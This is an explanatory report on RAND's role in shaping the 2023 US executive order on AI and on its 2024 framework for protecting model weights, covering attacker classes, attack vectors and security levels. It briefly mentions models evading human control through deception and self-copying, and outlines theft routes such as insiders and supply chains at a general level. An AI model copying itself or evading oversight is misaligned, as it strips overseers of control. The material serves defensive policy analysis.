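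Supporters and critics largely agree that government lacked people who understood the technology. Zwetsloot said that in an ideal world agencies would employ their own experts, partly so that company lobbyists could not overpower them. Donors had been filling such gaps for years. TechCongress' *Announcing our June 2023 Fellows' Placements* (2023) set a goal of placing 24 technologists in Congress that year, more than Horizon's first class. The shortage is a good reason for an office to accept a fellow but a weaker one for letting one donor pay, since Congress could spend public money on the same expertise or accept help from funders who disagree with one another.

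Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought that last remedy was a long way off. She told Bordelon that groups concerned with bias, privacy and other present harms had far less money and coordination than Open Philanthropy's network. Cruz attacked the same network, accusing it of helping big AI companies stifle competition. His letter to NSF, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, cites Bordelon's article, so the two complaints share some evidence.

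### What the numbers show

CAST had grown to about 75 full-time staff by 2026, according to RAND's *Associate Director of Operations, CAST*. That is a large group for a field this new, but the figure doesn't show how many people went on to government. In September 2024 Cruz asked Matheny to identify every RAND employee, fellow and consultant who had worked with or for the federal government, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024). A complete answer, with dates and job titles, would provide that number, which is missing from RAND's recruitment notices.

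Even that count would be a poor measure of influence. Offices that already care about AI are more likely to ask for a fellow, so a senator who hosts one and later writes an AI bill might have written it anyway. The count would also treat very different posts as equal. The news outlet Semafor called Buchanan "one of the key architects" of the Biden administration's limits on chip exports to China, but he would count the same as a junior fellow who spent six months answering letters. To judge whether a placement mattered, a researcher would need drafts of the policy from before and after the person arrived, and would need to know who else was arguing for the same change.

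## RAND and the 2023 executive order on AI

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development of AI, on 30 October 2023. RAND staff helped the White House draft it. In the preceding eight months, RAND's president, Jason Matheny, and Jeff Alstott, the founding director of TASP, had made recommendations to Congress on what the government should do. Readers can compare these recommendations with the order clause by clause, which makes this the best documented case of RAND's AI work reaching policy.

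### What the order required

Most of the order instructed federal agencies, but Section 4.2 also placed duties on private companies (Federal Register, 2023). It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model." The term covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to security. The order gave three examples of that risk: making it much easier for non-experts to acquire biological or other weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

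Developers had to report their training plans and how they protected training from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights, how they protected those weights physically and digitally, and the results of red-team tests, in which people play the attacker to find a system's dangers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, would write guidance for those tests. Until it did, developers had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

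These duties applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, until Commerce chose a different definition. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 at the start of the Korean War. It lets a president put defence orders ahead of other orders, support the production of critical goods and collect information from industry. Biden used the last of these powers. The order linked its rule about dangerous models to this law about supply by stating that its aim was to "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI".

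Biden didn't need a vote in Congress because he used an existing law. For the same reason, the next president could undo the order alone, as President Trump did on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

Section 4.2 required little beyond disclosure. A developer with poor security could comply by describing it accurately, and the section gave officials no power to stop a model's release because of its red-team results.

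### What RAND's leaders had recommended

Matheny's proposals became more specific during the spring. In his testimony to a Senate committee on 8 March, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023), he suggested that the government consider a regulatory framework for AI and requirements to track where high-performance computing hardware went and what people used it for. He did not name a law that would allow this or a threshold for which hardware to cover.

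On 19 April 2023, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Matheny urged a Senate armed services subcommittee to have the Defense Department "use Defense Production Act authorities" to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. He suggested thresholds of 1,000 AI chips, 10^27 bit operations and 100 billion parameters. He also wanted defence contracts to require AI developers to protect large models from theft, and to require both developers and cloud providers to check who their customers were. Alstott emailed his licensing proposal to the Omidyar Network the same day.

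On 22 June Matheny told the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology that companies should report clusters, training runs and models "involving over 10 to the 26th operations", according to the hearing transcript, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The April figure of 10^27 bit operations is about 6 × 10^25 operations if each operation handles 16-bit numbers, so the change was smaller than it looks. He also recommended risk assessments before the training of very large models, and safety evaluations and red-team tests before their release.

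Matheny also suggested requiring any cloud provider with a federal contract to demand safety testing from all its customers, including those with no government business. He compared this to the Common Rule, under which a research organisation that receives federal money must hold its partners to federal standards for experiments on people. The order did not adopt his suggestion.

Alstott (2023) gave the fullest list of recommendations in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, his testimony to another Senate subcommittee on 19 September, six weeks before the order. In a letter to Matheny dated 13 September 2024, Senator Ted Cruz argued that the order "captures all six" of Alstott's recommendations (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), but the texts of the testimony and the order don't support this.

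| What Alstott recommended | What section 4 of the order did |
|---|---|
| Operators of clusters with over 10,000 advanced chips report them, secure them and check who runs very large computations on them | Required reports on large clusters; told Commerce to propose that US cloud providers report foreign customers who train large models |
| Developers keep models trained with over 10^26 operations safe from theft | Required developers to report what protection they had |
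| Independent assessors examine these models before and during training and before release, and unsafe models can be held back | Required developers to report their own red-team results |
| Companies and agencies get a legal safe harbour for sharing safety problems | Had no equivalent |
| Sellers of synthetic DNA, and of machines that make it, check their customers | Ordered a framework to encourage sellers to screen customers |
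| Sellers screen synthetic DNA above a set length, such as 50 base pairs, for dangerous sequences | Put screening in the same framework, with no set length; told agencies to make researchers they fund buy from sellers that follow it |

Five of Alstott's six proposals have some counterpart in the order, but each counterpart is weaker. The greatest difference is over independent assessment, which Alstott compared to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches, where the agency can refuse to allow a launch.

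The order also set a looser threshold for clusters, at 10^20 operations per second. An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 1 to 4 quadrillion operations per second, depending on the number format, so a cluster would need about 25,000 to 100,000 of them to reach the threshold. Alstott had suggested a threshold of 10,000 chips, and Matheny had suggested 1,000 in April.

The executive order's 10^26 threshold for models matched the figure given by RAND's Jeff Alstott. He described it as "several times larger than any AI system made before", so probably no existing model exceeded it when Biden signed the order.

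### Politico's investigation

In mid-December 2023, Politico published an article by Brendan Bordelon on RAND's role in the order. According to the letter that the Senate Commerce Committee published, Bordelon reported that Alstott and other RAND personnel had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. The letter also cites the article as reporting that Matheny acknowledged, a few days before the signing, that RAND had helped draft the order.

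Bordelon had obtained a recording of an internal RAND meeting. Schreckinger (2023) recounted in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, a Politico newsletter, that some employees worried that taking Open Philanthropy's money had made RAND a way to insert effective altruism's ideas into policy. The article described Matheny and Alstott as well-known effective altruists and said they had worked together in the Biden White House.

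In an interview for the newsletter, Bordelon said it wasn't necessarily unusual for officials to move to a think tank and keep advising their old offices. He was more concerned about their links to a movement with close ties to the leading AI companies. He said Open Philanthropy usually attached few conditions to its money beyond naming a subject, but gave so much that people in Washington who doubted the catastrophic risks had become reluctant to say so on the record. Such reluctance would be harmful, but it is inherently hard to document.

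RAND and Bordelon agreed that RAND had contributed to the order but disagreed about how much. According to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023), RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday responded that RAND exists to do research on important topics and share it with policymakers. A RAND spokesperson also described the work as initial recommendations for some of the provisions.

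Sella Nevo, then director of RAND's Meselson Center, gave VentureBeat a longer rebuttal that month. He complained of the article's "conspiratorial tone" and said that advising policymakers is "literally what we do." He said his centre had not been directly involved in the order and had not known about it, though he thought the centre's work might have indirectly influenced parts unrelated to security. He added that AI companies had already made voluntary commitments to the White House to secure model weights, months before his team's report on the subject.

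Nevo's denial covers only his own centre, where Alstott didn't work. Alstott and Matheny were also two of Nevo's four co-authors on the report on model weights. The voluntary commitments from July are a better argument, because they show that the White House was already interested in protecting weights. But Matheny had recommended security requirements against model theft in April.

In his letter, Cruz presented RAND's role as part of a plan to censor speech and protect large AI companies. His account of RAND's connections is unreliable. He wrote that Matheny sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, though Matheny had left it nine months earlier, and he called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of AI companies, though it was a separate grantmaker. He correctly noted that Tasha McCauley, an adjunct researcher at RAND, had been on OpenAI's board until November 2023.

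Others made a more careful case that such rules protect large companies. Deborah Raji of Berkeley argued in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that a licensing system would entrench the few companies able to cope with it. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, replied that rules for frontier models would burden the richest developers, not smaller ones. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had publicly opposed licensing that June because it "looks like picking winners".

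The order did not require a licence, so neither side's prediction fits it well. A company that could afford to train a model using 10^26 operations could easily afford to write a report about it, and a start-up with a smaller general-purpose model did not have to report anything.

### The House Science Committee's letter

The order gave NIST much of the work, and the Biden administration set up an AI Safety Institute there to do it. On 14 December 2023, six members of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, about how the institute would fund outside research. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) reported that the signatories included the committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren.

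NIST staff had told the committee's staff on 2 November that the agency intended to give AI safety grants to two outside groups, with no apparent competition or public notice. NIST didn't mention the plan at a public session on 17 November or at a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December. The lawmakers complained about this. They also wrote that outside groups working on AI safety often "hide behind secrecy", "fail to provide evidence of their claims" and disagree on basic definitions. They expected NIST to hold grant recipients to the same scientific standards as other federally funded researchers.

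The letter didn't name the two groups. Politico's 26 December article *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* reported that RAND was one of them, citing two unnamed sources, an AI researcher and a policy specialist at a large technology company. A spokesperson for Lucas would neither confirm nor deny it, and RAND didn't answer Politico's questions about a partnership. NIST said it was "exploring options for a competitive process" and that "no determinations have been made".

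In a footnote, the lawmakers cited a recent RAND report on AI and biological attacks as a worrying example of research that had not gone through academic peer review. RAND chooses its own reviewers and decides whether to publish, whereas at a journal, editors with no stake in the study make those decisions. The lawmakers also had reason to ask for evidence. In September, Alstott had told senators that existing models could assist nonstate actors with biological attacks that would cause pandemics, but his written testimony cited no experiment for this claim.

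If RAND was one of the intended recipients, the lack of competition mattered more than usual. RAND staff had helped draft an order requiring NIST to write guidance on testing AI models, and NIST would then have paid RAND for AI safety research without inviting other bids. The lawmakers' demand for open competition was a sensible remedy, even for people who expected RAND to do the research well.

### Technical help or lobbying

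Federal tax law limits how much lobbying a charity may do, but it defines lobbying as trying to influence legislation. Helping the White House write an executive order doesn't count, even if the adviser argues hard for a particular clause. Alstott's licensing proposal, which he shared with congressional staff, came closer to the legal definition, although the law exempts nonpartisan analysis. The dispute over the order is about whether RAND supplied skills that officials lacked or changed their decisions.

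Matheny's April testimony is the best evidence that RAND did more than help officials, at their request, word a policy they had already chosen. He proposed using the Defense Production Act to obtain reports on clusters, training runs and trained models, and six months later the order used the Act to require reports on all three. The shared threshold of 10^26 is weaker evidence, because anyone looking for a round number just above the largest existing models could have chosen it.

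But Matheny may not have been the source of the idea. He and Alstott had left the White House only the year before, and they may have been developing a plan that officials there were already discussing. Others were also asking for parts of what became section 4. Luke Muehlhauser had called for strict security and testing of frontier models two days before Matheny's April testimony. At the House hearing in June, Rumman Chowdhury, then at Harvard, asked for government support for independent red-teaming and said she was helping to design a very large red-teaming exercise with White House support. She was not an ally of RAND's, and in December she praised the House committee's letter and criticised "ideological and political perspectives wrapped up in scientific language".

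The White House also had its own reasons to act. According to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, led the work on the order and worried especially about people's ability to tell what is real. The order accordingly includes provisions on labelling AI-generated content. Despite its attention to catastrophic risks, it also has sections on workers, civil rights and privacy. The new reporting duties for AI developers, however, were in the part that RAND had helped to write.

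Matheny and Alstott both favoured licensing, but the executive order did not include it. A licensing system would probably have needed a new law, so its absence may reflect the limits of presidential power more than officials' resistance to RAND.

Personal ties also make the term "request" less clear. While at the White House, Matheny recruited Benjamin Buchanan to help shape the administration's AI policy. Officials who ask a former colleague for advice may choose him because they already agree with him.

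Most likely, officials already wanted some oversight of the largest models, and RAND's staff showed them a practical way to get it without Congress. Dated drafts of section 4.2 would test this. If the Defense Production Act was in a White House draft before RAND proposed using it, RAND mainly helped with the details, but if it appeared only afterwards, RAND probably changed the order's most forceful provision. In his letter, Cruz asked Matheny to explain RAND's role in detail, but the White House drafts would be better evidence than RAND's account.

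## The 2024 framework for protecting model weights

Biden's executive order required developers of the largest AI models to report how they protected their weights, but it gave officials no scale for judging the answers. RAND was already developing such a scale. Its researchers published an interim report in 2023 that identified about 40 ways to steal a model, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. RAND announced the final version, *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), on 30 May 2024 in its newsletter *One Way to Make AI More Secure*. The report sorts attackers into five classes and describes five levels of defence to match.

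Unlike Jeffrey Ladish and Lennart Heim's 2022 forum post, the framework offered a way to judge a company's defences. Sella Nevo was the lead author, and four of his five co-authors, including Jeff Alstott, also worked at RAND. The fifth, Dan Lahav, came from Pattern Labs, which is now called Irregular. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* lists him as the company's chief executive.

### Why the researchers chose weights

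Training a frontier model is expensive, and it produces a single set of numbers, the model's weights. Nevo and colleagues cite estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids paying for the chips, data and engineering.

The researchers estimate that running a stolen model costs less than half a cent in computing per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. At that price, the cost of training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. (They convert their estimate to $0.0065 per word, but it should be per thousand words.) The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure it had before training, but may be able to work that out from the weights.

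Theft also ends the developer's control of the model. Nevo explained in an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), that a developer can monitor what customers do through its online service, but not what a thief does on other computers. A thief can also retrain the model to remove its built-in refusals, as people learned from Llama, a Meta model that leaked in 2023. Nevo didn't consider that leak a major security failure, because Meta was giving the model to almost anyone who asked and planned to release it anyway.

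Nevo was more concerned about misuse of a stolen model than about economic competition between countries. A model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer has released a better one. He agreed that a stolen model matters less for economic competition because it will soon be out of date, though he thought a theft could still save the thief years.

Weights are also easier to guard than the other parts of an AI system. Many engineers need to know the architecture and could disclose it from memory, and much of the training data comes from public sources. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes of storage, which makes copying them easier to notice or prevent, and most staff who use a model never need to read the whole file.

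Protecting weights still leaves a developer's methods exposed. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that a stolen training technique can help a well-equipped rival build several generations of models, whereas stolen weights let a thief use only one. The 2024 study also leaves out tampering with a model, misuse of a developer's online service, and what to do after a theft. It excludes publicly released models because guarding one copy of a public file achieves nothing.

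### The interviews

The researchers interviewed 32 experts, although they give the number as 31 in their conclusion. Six were national security officials who specialised in information security, and six were prominent security experts from industry. Eight worked on security at frontier AI companies, and six more held other senior jobs there. Four were independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialised in insider threats. The researchers also read academic papers, government guidance, security companies' reports and press accounts of past attacks.

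More than half of the experts had worked at a frontier AI company. They knew which defences already existed and which new ones would slow their colleagues down, but they also had a stake in how demanding the framework was. Only six came from government, where most of the knowledge about advanced state hacking is. Many of the national security experts said the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so outsiders can't check much of the evidence about the most dangerous attackers.

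### Five classes of attacker

The framework first defines operational capacity (OC), which classifies an attack by the people, time, money and access behind it. The figures in this table are approximate upper limits for each class.

| Class | People and time | Budget | Existing resources | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, for several days | $1,000 | None | Hobbyists; skilled hackers attacking at random |
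| OC2 | One broadly capable person, for several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months; or an insider | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure; or an insider's access | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, for a year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers, such as legal cover | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
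| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, for several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The classes describe operations rather than organisations, so an intelligence agency might mount an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another. According to Nevo and colleagues, the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. They also cite a press report that US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, which makes that rate plausible. OC5 operations are much rarer. A developer has to worry about one only if a state makes stealing its model a top priority, and the developer is unlikely to know when that happens.

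Each class has all the capacities of the classes below it, so the scale combines money, skill and access in a single ranking. This ranking suits criminals and states better than insiders, because a senior researcher may have no hacking skills but be able to open the file containing the weights. The team put insiders in OC3 because defending against them costs about as much as defending against a criminal syndicate, although the two defences only partly overlap.

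### Attack vectors and their scores

Next, the researchers listed attack vectors, meaning methods that could bring an attacker closer to the weights. They included a method if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully, if several experts testified to real cases that weren't public, or if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely to work. The final list has 38 vectors in nine categories.

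| Category | Vectors | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Making a computer follow the attacker's commands |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Obtaining or misusing people's login details |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Breaking the system that decides who gets in |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a copy or an entrance that it doesn't protect |
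| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Exploiting AI software, or imitating a model from its answers |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping, or reaching isolated computers |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Entering buildings or handling equipment |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Going through the developer's suppliers |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Recruiting, pressuring or planting people |

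A developer has to defend against all nine categories of attack, because strong defences in one don't make up for weak ones in another. Nevo's example of a supply chain attack was the SolarWinds hack, which began in 2019. Hackers believed to work for Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a backdoor in software updates from SolarWinds, a company that helps businesses manage their networks. About 18,000 organisations installed the updates. The hackers went on to attack more than 200 of them further, including Microsoft and the Pentagon, and went undetected for about 14 months.

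The experts then helped score each vector from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker, based on the estimated chance that a single operation would succeed. The scores rise in steps of 20 percentage points, from 1 for a chance of up to 20 percent to 5 for more than 80 percent. They apply to a hypothetical average technology company with only basic security. An operation counts as a success if it helps the attacker get closer to the weights, even if many obstacles remain.

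Experts first gave their own estimates, then commented on draft scores, and finally discussed them at workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave a range or a written opinion instead of a number. Nevo and colleagues therefore describe the final scores as a rough "center of mass" of expert opinion rather than mathematical averages. They overruled experts who called an attack infeasible when documented cases showed otherwise. The table doesn't show how much the experts disagreed. A score of 3 could mean that everyone thought the chance was about even, or that half the experts thought the attack would nearly always work and half thought it would nearly always fail.

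The scores rise steeply with the attacker's resources. No vector scores above 3 for amateurs (OC1), while 20 of the 38 score 5 for OC5. Ten vectors score above 1 at OC1. Another five first score above 1 at OC2, fourteen at OC3, eight at OC4 and one at OC5. The largest increase therefore comes at OC3, the level of criminal syndicates and insiders, which is below that of state attackers.

The researchers describe a score of 1 as "likely infeasible", which is generous to the defender because an attacker can try more than once. If an attack has a 10 percent chance of working, ten independent attempts have about a 65 percent chance of at least one success. The researchers acknowledge that repeated attempts raise the risk, but each score covers only one operation.

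### From attacks to defences

The last step was to assign defences to five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is the protection a system needs against attackers in the operational capacity class of the same number. A defence against a particular attack goes in the lowest level whose matching class scores above 1 for that attack.

One of the human intelligence vectors, for example, scores 1 for OC1, OC2 and OC3, 3 for OC4, and 5 for OC5. A company defending against criminals can ignore it, because even a well-funded syndicate has at most a 20 percent chance of success. A state running a standard operation has a 40 to 60 percent chance, so the countermeasure against this vector belongs at SL4. If the vector had scored 2 for OC3, the countermeasure would belong at SL3.

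Nevo and colleagues write that eight attack vectors are likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. Their table contains nine, eight of which first score above 1 at OC4 and one only at OC5, and their summary gives the number as "about a dozen". Four of the nine involve physical access and two involve human intelligence, so a company that wants to stop attacks by states needs guards, trusted hardware and careful vetting as well as better software.

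The researchers started from this rule, then adjusted the levels over several rounds of discussion with experts, partly because defences affect one another and partly because any of them can fail. They describe this as a matter of judgement rather than a strict formula.

The scores estimate how often an attack would succeed against a company with basic security. They do not cover an OC4 operation against a company that had reached SL4. The method did not include a red-team attack on a system built to one of the levels, so the claim that a given set of defences would stop a given class of attacker rests on expert opinion.

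### What each level demands

The researchers wrote a benchmark for each level, listing what they estimate to be the minimum defences. Each benchmark includes all the defences from the levels below it.

**SL1** can probably stop amateurs. A company gets much of this protection by using modern devices and a standard cloud provider. Under the benchmark in RAND (2024), staff with sensitive access need more than a password to log in, the company encrypts the weights and records who opens them, and its IT team normally installs software updates within two weeks.

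**SL2** can probably stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals. A company at this level keeps weights only on servers, and staff use physical security keys for sensitive work. Accredited outsiders test the defences, and a qualified team is on call at all hours. Most of these are established industry practices, and the hard part is applying them everywhere. SL2 does not cover insiders, who are among the biggest remaining risks.

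**SL3** can probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Far fewer people can reach the weights, and they must use software designed to make copying difficult. The company runs a programme to detect insider threats and checks its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners. It also hires an elite red team and gives the team access to the system's design and code. Because an attacker may already have unexpected access, SL3 requires two independent layers of security.

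Nevo used simple arithmetic to explain why the number of people with access matters. Suppose 50 employees can read the weights and the company is 98 percent sure that each one won't leak them. If their decisions are independent, the chance that none of them leaks the weights is only about 36 percent. Cutting the number to ten raises it to about 82 percent, which is still poor protection for something worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The company therefore also has to make it hard for the remaining few to copy the file.

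**SL4** can probably stop most standard operations by leading state hacking groups. The company can no longer rely on software alone for its most important protections, so it uses hardware to limit how quickly data can leave the system that stores the weights. It also uses confidential computing, in which special hardware protects the weights even while a processor is using them. The company bans unauthorised devices, occasionally tests employees' integrity and vets its investors. SL4 requires four independent layers of security, and the researchers expect it to reduce productivity and convenience much more than the lower levels do.

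Nevo and colleagues define **SL5** more cautiously, asking only that a company could plausibly claim its system would stop most OC5 operations. Except when the model is serving users, its weights stay on a network with no outside connection. The company supervises everyone with physical access and protects its executives and the staff who handle sensitive material. It makes its own hardware and software or buys them from an extremely reliable source. SL5 requires eight independent security layers, and the overall protection should equal what the US government requires for its most sensitive intelligence.

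Nevo argued that each added layer sharply reduces an attacker's chance of getting through. If every layer stopped half of all attacks, two layers would let through one attack in four, and eight would let through one in 256. This holds only if the layers fail independently, and one well-placed insider might be able to bypass several at once.

### What developers could achieve, and when

The researchers named eight urgent priorities for frontier developers in 2024:

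- write a security plan focused on theft of the weights
- keep all copies on a few controlled and monitored systems
- let fewer people access them
- make the software that uses them harder to copy from
- set up insider threat programmes
- add several layers of defence
- hire outside red teams that can realistically imitate the relevant attackers
- adopt confidential computing

Nevo and colleagues thought a developer could implement most of these measures within about a year if it prioritised them. Confidential computing would be harder because the technology wasn't yet ready for full commercial use. Most of the measures correspond to SL3, but the estimate doesn't cover everything SL3 requires. Many of the experts thought companies already had many of the defences in the lower levels.

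The researchers wrote that SL5 was not yet achievable because nobody could protect a model connected to the internet from the most capable attackers. This is a serious problem for companies that sell access to their models online. Developing and installing the missing defences might take five years, or until about 2029. These defences include hardware that lets people use a model without exposing its weights, and completely isolated networks for training and research. The researchers doubted that companies would do this work without outside pressure, and thought achieving all of SL5 would probably require help from national security agencies.

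*Securing AI Model Weights* generally advised companies to finish one security level before investing in the next, because costs rise quickly. But it advised companies that expect to need several levels within a few years to start the slowest work early. Redesigning a data centre, for example, can't wait until a dangerous model is ready.

The researchers did not say which models need which security level, which depends on what a model can do, whether its abilities threaten national security, and whether people can already get the same abilities elsewhere. They also said the benchmarks were not a complete standard or compliance rules. Companies and governments later used the levels in commitments and proposals anyway, and critics disputed how well the levels suited that purpose.

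### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. At SL3, some wanted slightly more protection, some slightly less, and others wanted to add or remove a few measures. Their disagreements about SL4 and SL5 were more fundamental. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

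This is the framework's main weakness, because its usefulness to governments depends on distinguishing security that stops criminals from security that stops states. SL4 and SL5 waste a great deal of money and time if the first group is right, and give false confidence if the second is. Averaging the two views does not show which is correct.

Several experts insisted that weights couldn't be secure unless a company cut the number of people who could access them, perhaps to the low tens, while others called this unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. The experts also disagreed about limiting how much data can leave a system that uses the weights. Some considered this extremely useful and nearly painless, while others said it wouldn't stop theft and would badly disrupt legitimate work. The most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those that would seriously harm productivity, collaboration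 and company culture.

Experts also disagreed more about physical attacks, supply chains, eavesdropping and human intelligence operations than about ordinary hacking. Most agreed that nobody knew how feasible the AI-specific attacks were, that insiders were a major risk, that good basic security infrastructure was essential, and that confidential computing was a sensible next step.

Nevo and colleagues thought their assessment was more likely to understate the threat than a reader might assume. States probably have methods unknown to outside experts, and they can reuse tools they have already paid for, so an attack may cost them much less than its market price. The framework also assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights secretly. Protecting the weights would be much harder for a company whose own government might send agents or soldiers to take them.

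### Who contributed

RAND revised the report in June 2024 to add acknowledgments. The researchers thank 18 experts by name and others who did not want to be named. The acknowledgments don't list the experts' employers, but many of the experts were well known. Jason Clinton led security at Anthropic, Vijay Bolina at Google DeepMind and Phil Venables at Google Cloud. Anne Neuberger was President Biden's deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology, and Chris Inglis had been the first US national cyber director.

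The list also includes people from AI safety research, such as Paul Christiano, who had just joined the US AI Safety Institute, and Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung, who worked at its British counterpart. Those credited with help in editing, reviewing and strategic thinking include Lennart Heim; Jason Matheny, a co-author of the interim report; and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy.

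Karnofsky's inclusion in the acknowledgments is relevant because gifts paid for the study and Open Philanthropy was RAND's largest known donor for AI work. The acknowledgments don't say what he contributed, so they can't show whether he influenced the findings. RAND's formal peer reviewers were Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security and Michael Vermeer of RAND. The researchers also state that not every expert they consulted supports every conclusion. The acknowledgments therefore show that the team had access to senior officials and company security chiefs, but not that these people or their employers endorsed the five levels.

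## How the security levels were adopted, disputed and extended

RAND's scale gave AI developers a public way to describe which attackers they planned to stop. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since written its levels into their safety policies, which explain how each company will handle dangerous abilities in its models. OpenAI doesn't mention the levels in the policy it wrote to comply with new laws. None of the three companies claims in these documents to have reached a particular RAND level.

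### What developers have promised

Google DeepMind uses the scale most fully. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, recommends a security level for each dangerous ability.

| What the model can do | Recommended level |
|---|---|
| Help people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ |
| Give enough help with major cyberattacks to cause severe harm | 2+ |
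| Change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically enough to cause severe harm | 2+ |
| Speed up AI progress substantially beyond its historical rate | 3 |
| Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | 4 |

Google DeepMind added its own Level 2+, which builds on SL2 with measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. SL3 covers largely the same attackers, so the company has taken on much of SL3's goal without promising to meet SL3.

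Google DeepMind argues that the people who would gain most from a model's help with biological weapons probably couldn't carry out a theft at the OC3 level. The company overlooks the possibility that a more capable thief could sell the weights or post them online. For cyberattacks, it accepts that a state might want the model but expects automated defences to limit the damage, so it thinks stronger security is probably not worth the harm to innovation.

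The company follows RAND's goals and principles but not the lists of concrete measures. It can also accept weaker security than it recommends if other developers don't protect similar models any better, or if it thinks the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. A newsletter review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed level 2+ as a higher standard than before but noted that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

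Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. The company says it can't commit to following this recommendation alone. It plans to maintain or improve its existing protections, which it calls ASL-3, and to fund "moonshot R&D for security" against the best-resourced attackers.

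Before February 2026, Anthropic had promised to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains why Anthropic weakened that promise. Anthropic now argues that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise it might fall behind, which it thinks would be bad for safety. To justify the change, Anthropic also cited RAND's finding that SL5, the highest security level, wasn't yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

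Google DeepMind makes a similar argument about collective action, and the argument is partly right. If several companies have equally capable models, a thief can steal the worst-protected one, so an expensive defence at one company achieves little. The argument doesn't apply to a company whose model is well ahead of the others, because a thief can't steal an equivalent from a rival. Anthropic accepts this to some extent. If it has clear evidence of a significant lead in highly capable models, it promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk.

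OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. For security, it relies on ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and on SOC 2 audits, in which outside accountants examine a company's controls. It also lists defences that RAND recommended, such as encrypting weights, requiring several people to approve access and hiring red teams. The certificates show that a company runs its controls properly, but not whether those controls would stop a criminal gang or an intelligence agency.

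### Estimates of actual security

In a talk published on 30 May 2025, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a group working towards SL5, roughly estimated that most frontier developers were between finishing SL2 and being solidly at SL3 (Thiergart 2025, *Security*). A few were perhaps starting on parts of SL4, and some were much further behind. The estimate was a personal judgement based on contact with the companies.

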